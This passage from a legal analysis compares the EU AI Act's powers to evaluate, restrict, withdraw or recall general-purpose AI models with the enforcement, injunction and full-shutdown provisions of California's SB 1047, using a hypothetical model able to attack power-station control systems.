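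The association also worried that one expert could examine several competing companies' models and carry secrets between them. The draft only asked the Commission to take an expert's security arrangements into account. The final version requires the Commission to assess those arrangements before appointing anyone. It also extends Article 78(2) to experts, so they must have adequate cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need. However, it sets no particular security standard, and an expert may still work on competing models.

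CCIA Europe's objection to using panel members is legally weaker, since Article 92 expressly allows it. But it points to a real problem, which is that a scientist who voted for an alert about a model might then test that model. The panel's rules require the Commission to check whether an evaluation would compromise the expert's current work for the panel, but they do not mention whether that work would compromise the evaluation. A provider can now raise the matter, but the Commission can end the appointment based on the provider's observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the legal criteria.

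### What SB 1047 would have made developers disclose

SB 1047 had no equivalent to Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have given the Attorney General the right to read a developer's full safety and security protocol even before training began. The state would have known how the developer planned to test its model, but not what the tests found. Developers would have had to keep their test records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards, but the bill gave the Attorney General no express right to see them.

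The main account of the results would have been the statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to give the result of the pre-release assessment, describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, and explain how the signing officer had checked compliance. The first statement was due no later than 30 days after the developer released the model or first used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company whose engineers worked with a new model for two months before launch would therefore have had to file before launch, but a company that went straight from testing to launch could have filed up to 30 days afterward.

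From 2026, an outside auditor would have seen unredacted material each year and reported on the developer's compliance, including any breaches, and the Attorney General could have requested the full report. However, the developer would have chosen the auditor. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, so the first year's auditors would have had to rely on "best practices", although the field had hardly any. Because audits would have been annual, a model could have been on sale for most of a year before the auditor looked at it.

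Urgent news would have come through incident reports, due within 72 hours of the developer learning of an incident or of facts that made one reasonably likely. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape, malicious use or accidental release of its weights;
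- a critical failure of the controls on it;
- unauthorised use of it to cause or materially enable critical harm.

SB 1047's definition of a reportable incident did not require anyone to have been hurt. The Code's reporting deadlines mostly depend on harm. It allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for a serious injury, though it also allows five days for stolen or escaped weights. A single death connected to a chatbot would be reportable in the EU but would usually have fallen outside the Californian definition.

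The bill's whistleblower rules were probably its best source of early warnings. Employees could have told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a breach, or about any AI model that they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. The rules would also have covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers could not have used employment contracts to silence them, and would have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive protects people who report infringements of the AI Act, so it offers less help to someone who sees a danger but no clear breach.

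Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and show the Attorney General their records on request. These records could have revealed a developer that had reported nothing to the state.

### What a subpoena would have added

The Attorney General could also have used investigative powers outside SB 1047. *Government Code section 11180*, on the legal site Public.Law, lets the head of any state department investigate matters under the department's jurisdiction, and the Attorney General heads California's Department of Justice. *Government Code section 11181*, on the same site, lists the tools, including written questions and subpoenas for documents, "tangible things" and testimony. The Attorney General could have used these to demand the test records and question the people who made them.

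The Attorney General can demand evidence before filing a lawsuit. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), which arose from an antitrust investigation, the California Supreme Court held that the state may do this without bringing charges, even "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". The demand must fall within the Attorney General's authority, be reasonably definite, and ask for relevant information. A corporation cannot refuse to produce its records by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination.

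If a company ignores a subpoena, though, the Attorney General has to ask a court to enforce it. When Rocklite failed to respond, getting a court order took three weeks. Rocklite ignored that too, and a judge fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents. Eight months after the original subpoena, the Supreme Court annulled the punishment because the papers lacked a notice that state law required for serving a corporation, so the lower court had never gained jurisdiction over Rocklite. A modern AI company would have far better lawyers than Rocklite, which made concrete blocks, and could dispute the relevance and scope of each demand and claim trade secret protection.

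Section 11181 does not mention testing. The Attorney General could have argued that a copy of the weights was a record or a tangible thing, but the section does not require anyone to set up access for evaluators or run new experiments for them. Section 2031.010 of California's Code of Civil Procedure does let the parties to a lawsuit test things and electronic data that the other side holds, subject to the judge's control. The Attorney General would therefore have had to sue before examining the inside of a model, with enough evidence from elsewhere to justify the suit.

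### One release under both laws

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to release a model on 1 March, and its tests in January show that the model can attack the control systems of power stations.

The AI Office would already know the model existed, because the company had to notify the Office. It would have the risk framework by late February and the Model Report by 1 March, or the detailed results about three weeks later if the company used the extension. It could ask about the tests in a dialogue at any point. Its power to compel an answer before release is disputed, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026).

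In California, the Attorney General would have had the protocol since before training. SB 1047 would not have required the company to report the January result immediately, because a worrying test score is not in itself a safety incident. If the company had not used the model internally, its statement would have been due on 31 March. But an employee could have gone to the Attorney General in January, and the Attorney General could have subpoenaed the test records at once. The company could not have argued that the law did not yet apply, because its duties began before training.

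Before release, the Attorney General would have had a clearer right than the Commission to demand documents, but might not have known which ones to ask for without a tip. After release, the Commission would be much better able to test the model, because it could obtain the weights, remove the safeguards and check whether the model can attack a power station. The Attorney General could have tested the public version as any customer could, but that version would probably refuse dangerous requests.

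## AI Office orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 is the only article of the AI Act that expressly lets the Commission ask a provider to take a general-purpose model off the market. The Commission would turn to it if, for example, it tested a model and found that it could attack a power station. The article leaves open how much the Commission has to prove. The Commission can also rely on a disputed rule on urgent measures in its own procedural regulation, and on its powers over products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model.

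### What the Commission can request

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the wording in force since July 2026, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request providers to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
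- restrict the making available of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 93(1)(a) of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The provision leaves out the safety duties in Article 55, so the Commission cannot request missing safety tests as a compliance measure. It would have to fine the provider for breaching Article 55, ask it to withdraw the model, or evaluate the model itself and then request mitigation.

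Under Article 93, a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (a "market order") only has to be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article would let the Commission request the withdrawal of a model because its provider lacks a copyright policy, even if the Commission had not evaluated the model or found any danger. The Commission would then need stronger evidence to request a mitigation such as a better filter than to request the removal of the whole model, which makes little sense.

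An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is more naturally seen as the strongest remedy for the other problems on the list, namely breaches of the rules and systemic risks. Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, supports this view by presenting withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the provider's obligations. Christoph also describes them as the most extreme response to non-compliance or serious systemic risk.

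A court would probably expect the Commission to show one or the other. It would also apply the EU's general principle of proportionality, which requires an authority to choose the least burdensome measure that achieves its aim. The Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a model over paperwork, but would have a much better case if the model could attack power stations and no filter reliably stopped it.

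Even on this reading, the Commission does not have to evaluate a model before issuing a market order. If the provider's Model Report showed that testers had easily bypassed the safeguards, the Commission could act on the report. Article 93 also does not require the Commission to consult the AI Board first, although it must do so before an evaluation.

### Why the word "request" matters

A provider has a legal duty to carry out an order to restrict, withdraw or recall its model, even though the Act calls the order a "request". Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". The preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, also treats such a failure as an infringement.

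An order is weak in that only the provider can carry it out. The Commission has no power under Article 93 to switch off servers, block a website or make a cloud company stop hosting a model. If the provider refuses to comply, the Commission has to open fining proceedings, send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The model can stay on sale throughout. Paying the fine would not take the model off the market, although continued refusal could justify another fine.

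Consumer organisations might be able to seek injunctions against providers in national courts, because Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws that approved organisations can enforce this way. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) brought this change into effect in July 2026. An organisation would have to show that the provider's breach harmed, or could harm, consumers as a group. That would be easier with a chatbot that endangers its own users than with a model that helps attackers.

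### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, and recalling one means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Omnibus amended other definitions in the article but left these two limited to systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which marks the changes. The definition of "making available on the market" expressly includes models, so a request to restrict a model's availability has a clearer legal basis than a request to withdraw or recall it.

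Article 93 refers to withdrawing and recalling models, but the Act defines those terms only for AI systems. This probably doesn't make the power unenforceable, because a court would be more likely to borrow the definitions for systems than to leave the words without meaning. The practical effect of an order would depend on whether the provider runs the model on its own servers or lets people download the weights.

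| Request | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Switch off a dangerous function, or serve only vetted customers in the EU | Allow new downloads only to vetted users |
| Withdraw | Stop offering the model to new EU customers and resellers | Take down the official download and ask other sites to do the same |
| Recall | Cut off existing EU customers | Ask everyone with a copy to delete it |

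A provider can end all use of a hosted model in the EU within hours, because the model runs on servers it controls. Cloud companies that resell the model may run their own copies, but the provider's contracts usually let it withdraw those too. The main weakness of a market order is that it covers only the EU, so someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European power station.

Recall would have little effect on a model whose weights can be downloaded. The provider cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer, and open licences generally allow people to pass copies on. The definition of recall covers "any measure aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system, so a provider could arguably comply by publishing a notice asking people to delete their copies. Withdrawal might slow the spread of a new model if it came within the first hours after release. After that,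 the Commission could do little through Article 93, which applies only to providers and not to the websites that host copies.

A market order could also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. Thousands of businesses may have built products on a popular model, and Article 93 does not entitle them to a hearing. The Commission would have to consider them when judging whether an order is proportionate. It could, for example, stop sales to new customers immediately and, if the danger were not too great, give existing customers a few weeks to switch.

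### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Many cases will probably end without an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

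In the power-station case, the provider might commit to blocking requests about industrial control systems, offering the full model only to vetted security firms, and reporting monthly on attempts to get around the block. This could protect the public sooner than a market order that the provider fought in court. The office does not have to hold a dialogue, so a provider cannot insist on one to delay a request. But Article 93 sets no deadline for the dialogue, so a provider could prolong it and keep its model on sale for months.

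The Act is less clear about what happens when a provider breaks a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure the European Commission requested, but a commitment is something the provider offered. The Omnibus expressly allows fines for breaking commitments about AI systems. For models, the Commission's procedural regulation lets it reopen fining proceedings it had closed. It could then pursue the original breach or request the measures it had held back, but this is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model.

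Christoph thinks the mechanism could work well if the office uses it early and openly, but he warns that vague assurances would show providers that it is reluctant to confront them. Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish its commitment decisions, though the Omnibus does require this for AI systems.

### The right to be heard

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on checking products and removing unsafe ones. In the consolidated version on EUR-Lex (2024), Article 18 requires an authority to give a company at least 10 working days to be heard before taking a measure against it. The authority must also state its exact grounds and tell the company how and by when it can challenge the measure. A market order will therefore normally take at least two weeks from the day the Commission tells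 the provider what it intends to do.

Article 18 makes an exception for urgent cases that involve health, safety or another public interest protected by the relevant law. The authority can then act immediately, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. If a model were helping people attack hospitals, the Commission could use this exception to issue a market order the same day.

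### Urgent measures under the procedural regulation

The Commission nevertheless wrote a separate urgent power into its procedural regulation. Article 5(3) lets it order temporary "interim measures", pending a decision in the case, before it opens fining proceedings. These can include preventing a general-purpose model "from being made available on the market". That wording would also fit a model not yet on sale, although it is disputed whether a provider can breach the Act that early.

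The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. It must also make a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation points to a breach. If a provider had complied with the Act but an unforeseeable flaw still made its model dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

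Interim measures under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, must last for a specified period. Article 5(3), which is a single sentence, sets no such limit. It also leaves unclear whether a measure continues once fining proceedings begin.

Ignoring an interim measure based only on Article 5(3) also carries no obvious penalty. Article 101 allows fines for breaching the AI Act itself or for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and ignoring this kind of interim measure is neither. The Commission could still fine the provider for the suspected infringement if it went on to prove it.

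### Whether the Commission could create this power

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3) from the draft. It argued that an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopts to work out the details of a law, cannot give the Commission powers that the law does not contain. In its view, the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems. It also said that a measure against a model could affect many products built on that model and might be "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models".

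In case the provision was kept, the association also asked for a right to be heard and a requirement to show a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission adopted neither. The final text is nearly identical to the wording that PPC Land (2026) reported from the March draft.

Part of CCIA Europe's argument goes too far, because Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to act against models. Its complaint about the right to be heard is also fairly weak, because Article 94 gives providers that right and an implementing regulation cannot take it away.

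The objection to the Commission's authority is more serious, and the regulation's legal basis strengthens it. The Commission relied on two provisions of the Act. Article 92(6) concerns evaluations, not market bans. Article 101(6) requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A ban is hard to describe as a safeguard for the provider, and Article 5(3) applies only before those proceedings open. The regulation's preamble explains most of its main provisions but not Article 5(3).

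The Digital Services Act supports the same conclusion. It contains an express power to order interim measures, in language close to that of Article 5(3). EU lawmakers adopted it less than two years before the AI Act, so they knew how to write such a power, but they did not include one for models in the AI Act.

The best reply is that Article 93 already gives the Commission this power. It does not require the Commission to open proceedings or finish an investigation before requesting that a provider withdraw a model, and Article 94 brings in an exception for urgent cases. On this view, Article 5(3) only sets out how the Commission will use the power in an emergency, and even limits it by requiring signs of an infringement.

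The Commission could also cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), a competition case. The regulation then in force allowed the Commission to order companies to end infringements but did not mention interim measures. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them anyway, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to have any effect. The court required that the case be urgent, that the measures be temporary and go no further than necessary, and that the companies keep their essential procedural rights.

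*Camera Care* helps the Commission but does not settle the matter. The court found the implied power in a regulation that already let the Commission order a company to stop, whereas the AI Act lets it "request" measures, with a fine for refusal. A judge might see little difference, since both create a legal duty, or might conclude that lawmakers chose the milder word deliberately. The case also concerned what the legislation itself allowed, so it does not establish that the Commission can fill a gap by writing its own rule.

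The usual test for that question comes from *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a dispute over a European network of job services. The Court of Justice held that an implementing act must follow the general aims of the law it implements and be necessary or appropriate for carrying out that law. It must not supplement or amend the law, even on minor points. In an earlier case about sea border patrols, the court also held that rules that seriously affect fundamental rights can require a decision by the legislature. A provider would argue that banning its main product seriously affects its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

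Member states' representatives on the AI Act's committee backed the regulation, but their support cannot give the Commission a power it lacks. The ordinary deadline for a direct challenge to the regulation passed in October 2026. If the Commission uses Article 5(3) against a provider, the provider can still challenge that decision and argue that Article 5(3) is invalid.

An interim measure based on Article 5(3) alone would probably fail. The Commission could avoid most of that risk by also basing an urgent decision on Article 93, meeting the conditions of both provisions, setting an end date and hearing the provider within days. It could then fine the provider if it refused to comply, and the decision would have a reasonable chance of remaining valid even if the court struck down Article 5(3).

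### Taking the product off the market

The AI Office can also act against a product built on the model. The Omnibus makes it solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in the same group. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps are examples. The office is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts. The office's powers over these systems began on 2 August 2026, the same day as its powers over models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

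The office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, which are much broader than those in Article 93. They let it require a company to fix, withdraw, recall or disable a product, and ban the product if the company fails to act. If there is no other effective way to deal with a serious risk, the office can require websites to remove content about the product and, if they refuse, require internet companies to restrict access to those sites.

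The Omnibus also lets the office inspect a company's premises in the EU, order it to preserve documents, and charge it for enforcement costs if it has broken the rules. If a company ignores an order, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. The Act does not give the office comparable powers to inspect premises or block websites when it enforces the rules on models.

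An urgent product ban would have a stronger legal basis than an interim measure against a model. The office normally has to send the company preliminary findings before it formally decides that a product breaks the rules. But recital 33 of the Omnibus expressly allows it to use the corrective measures in the Market Surveillance Regulation, including withdrawal and recall, and the urgency exception in Article 18 of that regulation applies to these measures. The office would only have to notify the national authorities concerned before restricting a product in their markets.

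It is difficult to find a rule that the product has broken, because the safety duties in Article 55 apply to models, not to AI systems such as chatbots. Chatbots must comply with the Act's bans and transparency rules, but the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. A chatbot that helped someone attack a power station might therefore break none of the rules for AI systems.

The office could argue that a model's danger is enough to justify an order, even without non-compliance, because Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation refers to "the non-compliance or the risk". But Article 16 covers products that may compromise "the health or safety of users", and most victims of an attack that cut off power would not be users of the model. Article 19 would give the office a better argument, because it requires authorities to act on products presenting a serious risk and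 does not mention users. No court has yet decided how these rules apply to a chatbot that helps someone harm others.

The product route works better when the breach is in the product itself. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned companies from selling AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless they have reasonable safeguards. If a company's chatbot breached this ban, the office could order it off the market without assessing the underlying model.

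A product ban would also leave the model available elsewhere, because the company could keep selling access to developers, whose products would remain the responsibility of national authorities. Banning only the company's own chatbot would be a poor solution for a model that can attack power stations. The ban could still put considerable pressure on a provider that has refused a market order and earns much of its income from the chatbot.

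### Challenging an order in court

A provider can challenge a market order in the General Court, the EU court that hears most cases against the Commission, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Recital 169 refers to review of "decisions", but Article 93 does not use that word for market orders. The Commission might therefore argue that an order is only a step towards a fine and that the provider must wait for the fine before suing.

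That argument would probably fail, because the EU courts look at whether a measure has binding legal effects, whatever its name, and a market order creates a duty that the Commission can enforce with a fine. Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation also requires the Commission to tell the provider how to challenge the measure. The provider would be wise to sue within the normal two-month limit, because if it waited for the fine, the court might refuse to consider whether the order was lawful.

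The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can annul a market order but cannot replace it with a milder measure. On technical questions, such as whether a model's safeguards are adequate, judges usually give the Commission some leeway, but they still check that its evidence is accurate and complete and supports its conclusion.

The order stays in force while the provider challenges it in court, unless the President of the General Court suspends it. To get a suspension, the provider has to show that its case has some merit and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The President then weighs the provider's interests against the public interest. Lost revenue does not usually count as irreparable, because the provider could claim compensation later. A start-up with one model might be able to show that the order would bankrupt it, but a large company would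 have to argue that it would permanently lose its market position.

A decision on suspension usually takes a few months. Amazon applied in July 2023 to suspend duties under the Digital Services Act, and in late September it won a suspension only of the duty to keep a public archive of its advertisements. The Commission appealed, and the Vice-President of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension in March 2024, after Amazon had avoided the duty for about six months. The main case normally takes well over a year, but a fast-track procedure can be quicker. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used one in a case about its status under EU competition rules for digital platforms, and lost in 2024 after eight months.

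In an emergency, the President can suspend a measure provisionally before the Commission replies. In 2001 the Commission used interim measures to order IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license its system for organising the data to competitors. The President suspended the order within days of the company's application and extended the suspension in October until the main judgment.

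The Commission may also choose to wait for a ruling on suspension before it enforces an order. In June 2004, Microsoft applied to suspend an order to share technical information with rivals and offer a version of Windows without its media player. The Commission did not enforce those requirements until the President rejected the application in December. It could do the same for an AI provider if the danger seemed manageable, and the model would then stay on sale for months.

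An order based on a serious threat to life would be much harder to suspend than the orders in the Microsoft and IMS Health cases, which concerned competition. In 1999 Pfizer asked the President to suspend an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed that only Pfizer made. The scientific evidence of danger to people was uncertain, but the President refused because he gave more weight to public health than to Pfizer's losses. The court did not decide the main case until 2002, when it upheld the ban. Even if an AI provider won its case after three years, its withdrawn model would be worth little, because competitors would have replaced their own models several times by then.

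## Injunctions under SB 1047

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to ask a judge for an injunction to take a model off the market, because the bill gave no official the power to order this directly. The injunction would have been temporary at first, and could have become permanent after a trial. But California makes it easier for public authorities than for private plaintiffs to get an injunction, and the final bill would have let the state seek one before anyone was harmed, although several commentators at the time thought it would not.

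### When the Attorney General could have sued

Section 22606(a) of the bill's final text would have let the Attorney General sue "for a violation of this chapter" and listed what the state could recover. Paragraph 1 limits the main civil penalties for developers to violations that cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or that pose an imminent risk to public safety. That limit does not apply to paragraph 4, which covers injunctions and declaratory relief (a court's ruling on what the law requires), or to paragraph 7, which covers any other appropriate relief. The state could therefore have sought an injunction over any breach, from a missing safety and security protocol to the release of a dangerous model.

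Anthropic (2024), which would have been subject to the bill, wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the Attorney General kept "broad authority to enforce the entire bill via injunctive relief", including before any harm occurred. The letter called this "a vector for overreach".

It is less clear whether the state could have sued over a planned release, since a developer does not break a ban on releasing a model until it releases one. Often, however, the state could have sued over an earlier breach, such as inadequate safeguards or failure to follow a protocol. California's Unfair Competition Law also allows an injunction against a business that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, and SB 1047 left remedies under other laws intact. The Attorney General could have brought claims under both laws in one complaint.

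### From complaint to contempt

In the earlier example, a company plans to release a model on 1 March, after tests in January showed that it can attack power stations. Suppose an employee alerts the Attorney General, who obtains the test records by 10 February. The state files a complaint in a superior court, California's trial court, and asks for a temporary restraining order to block the release until the judge can hear both sides properly.

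A judge can rule on a request for a restraining order within a day or two. The state would normally have to warn the company by ten o'clock on the previous court day. It would also have to show that serious harm was likely before a hearing could be held on normal notice. Courts enforce this condition. In *People v. Synanon Foundation, Inc* (Franson, 1979), a district attorney sued on 31 May 1977 to close a private airport that had no permit. On 22 June the court refused a restraining order because the district attorney had not shown any injury that would occur before the hearing, although it later granted a preliminary injunction.

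A fixed release date would have helped the state's case for an injunction, particularly if the company planned to publish the weights, because nobody could undo that release. If the model had already been on sale for six months without incident, the judge might reasonably have asked why the state could not wait another three weeks.

When a judge grants a restraining order without normal notice, the hearing on a preliminary injunction must follow within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. Otherwise the state must give 16 court days' notice, a little over three weeks. Judges usually base their decision on written statements from witnesses and experts. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial unless a court changes or lifts it.

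Big cases tend to take longer than these minimum periods. In May 2020, California's Attorney General and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as contractors. They asked for a preliminary injunction in late June and got one on 10 August. The Court of Appeal suspended it ten days later, then upheld it on 22 October. In early November, voters approved a ballot measure that let the companies keep using contractors, and the injunction never took effect.

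In California, an injunction that forbids an action normally stays in force during an appeal, while one that requires a party to take a new action is automatically suspended. An order not to release a model would stay in force, but an order to delete its weights would not. An order to stop serving existing customers is harder to classify. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), the California Supreme Court indicated that an order to stop repeated violations is still a prohibition, even if the defendant has to abandon an established practice. The Attorney General would therefore have had reason to word every request as a prohibition.

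To win a permanent injunction, the state would have had to prove its case at trial on the balance of probabilities. The trial would probably have come one to two years after the complaint. By then the company would have replaced the model, so the preliminary injunction would usually have decided the matter. Many companies would have settled after the ruling on the preliminary injunction and agreed to conditions that the court could enforce.

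A company that defied an injunction would have faced contempt proceedings. The state would have had to prove that the order was clear, and that the company knew about it, could obey it and deliberately did not. Each act of contempt is normally punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to five days in jail, or both. If the order requires something that a person is able to do, a judge can also jail that person until they do it, as the trial judge tried to do with Rocklite's officers. The fines would have been negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would probably have taken the prospect of jail seriously.

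### The test for a preliminary injunction

Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Robbins v. Superior Court* (1985), a private plaintiff has to persuade the judge on two connected questions: whether the plaintiff would suffer more from a refusal than the defendant would from an injunction, and whether the plaintiff has a reasonable probability of winning at trial.

Public authorities have an easier task under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). A county wanted to stop a hazardous-waste company from violating a zoning ordinance that specifically provided for injunctions, and Chief Justice Bird wrote the opinion that settled the test for such cases:

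1. The authority shows a reasonable probability that it will prove the violation at trial.
2. The court then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If it succeeds, the court weighs the actual harm to each side, together with the strength of the authority's case.

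According to Alexi's *When will a court order an injunction against a governmental entity*, the presumption exists because a legislature that bans an activity has already decided that the activity is against the public interest. SB 1047 specifically provided for injunctions, so the test would almost certainly have applied.

The Attorney General's power to seek injunctions would have been stronger than one of the bill's sponsors suggested. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable". That fairly describes the bar for a private plaintiff, but the Attorney General could have started with a presumption of public harm and left the company to rebut it.

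The presumption also applies when an authority seeks an order requiring a defendant to act, according to a case summary by the law firm Severson, although judges examine such orders more closely. The state would have found it easier to block the 1 March release than to make the company retrain the model.

The power-station company would have tried to rebut the presumption by pointing to lost sales and to rivals releasing their own models during the delay. Companies often make this argument. In *People v. Black Hawk Tobacco*, a cigarette seller on tribal land argued that an injunction would cause it irreparable harm, but the state still got the injunction. A large AI company could probably show that a delay of several months would cost it a great deal. The judge would have to weigh that loss against a possible attack on the power grid, and the strength of the state's evidence would matter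 much more.

A judge could have allowed the release with conditions instead of blocking it entirely. An injunction could have let the company sell the model only to vetted security firms, or release it to everyone once outside testers had failed to get past its filters. A company with a weak case might well have proposed such terms itself.

### Proving an unreasonable risk

To enforce the release ban in section 22603(c), the state would have had to show that the model was a covered model or a derivative of one, and that the company was about to release it or use it for a prohibited purpose. Neither should have been difficult to show for a frontier model above the threshold. The dispute would have been about whether there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

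The state would have had to prove only that the risk was unreasonable, not that an attack was likely. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. This definition is circular, but it is close to how negligence law works. In negligence cases, courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of preventing it and the value of the activity. The American judge Learned Hand expressed part of this test as a formula in 1947: a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

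Suppose releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on the grid from 0.1% to 0.6%. The expected extra damage is 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. If two more months of work on the filters would remove four-fifths of that added risk, the work is worth $40 million a year to the public. If the work costs the company $15 million, releasing the model without it looks unreasonable.

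In a real case, nobody would know these probabilities. The state's experts would describe how the model had broken into a simulated control system and how often testers had got past its filters. The company's experts would answer that real power stations have human operators and backup systems, and that skilled attackers already have good tools. California courts do not require a numerical calculation, so the judge would have to form a view from such evidence, quite possibly in a few weeks.

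The bill excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which would have given the company another defence. Other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so the company could not have defended itself by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same instructions. Pointing to a strong model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations might have helped, since SB 1047 would initially have treated that model as an ordinary public source. The defence would have been much weaker if the company's model could carry out the attack itself, because the exclusion was about information.

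The reasonable-care factors in section 22606(b) applied to the duty to put safeguards in place, but not to the release ban. They included the quality of the developer's protocol, how well the developer followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm. A careless developer could have breached the duty even if its model turned out to be fairly safe, so the Attorney General would probably have alleged breaches of both the duty and the ban.

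The power-station company would have argued that it tested the model thoroughly enough to find the danger. The records of that testing would also have been the state's best evidence that the danger was real. The company's record of following its protocol would have been more useful to the state if, for example, managers had skipped a required second round of testing to meet the release date. A judge does not need to know much about AI to decide whether a company did what it had promised in writing.

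The comparison with other developers would have depended on what the company's rivals did. The state could have argued that the company fell below the normal standard if rivals withheld models with similar abilities, but the company could have called its conduct normal if they released such models with similar filters.

### Full shutdown

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In the final text, this meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative the developer controlled. During a shutdown, the developer had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, for instance if a hospital or power company relied on the model.

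The bill placed a matching duty on operators of large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any computing resources the customer was using to train or run its models. The duty applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal connections, which would have included the big cloud providers' AI data centres.

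Under SB 1047, a judge could have ordered a shutdown through the general power to grant injunctions, but the Attorney General, the Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency could not. The developer could not have argued that a shutdown was technically impossible, because the bill already required it to be able to shut the model down. The state's case would have been easiest if the developer had kept the model running after the conditions for a shutdown in its own protocol were met. The state would then have had to prove only a breach of the protocol, not an unreasonable risk.

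The state would have had no obvious ground for suing a cloud company that had met its own duties under the bill. But California courts can enforce an injunction against anyone who knowingly helps the defendant disobey it, so the cloud company would have risked contempt if it kept running the model for the developer after learning of the order. The developer could not easily have escaped the injunction by moving the model to another company in its group, because the bill required courts to disregard corporate structures that the group had set up unreasonably to avoid liability and that would frustrate an injunction.

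A full shutdown would not have covered copies outside the developer's control. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, these included copies of an open-weight model run by other people. Stolen copies would also have been excluded. A judge could have ordered the developer to take down its official download, but the state would have needed an injunction before release to stop an open model from spreading.

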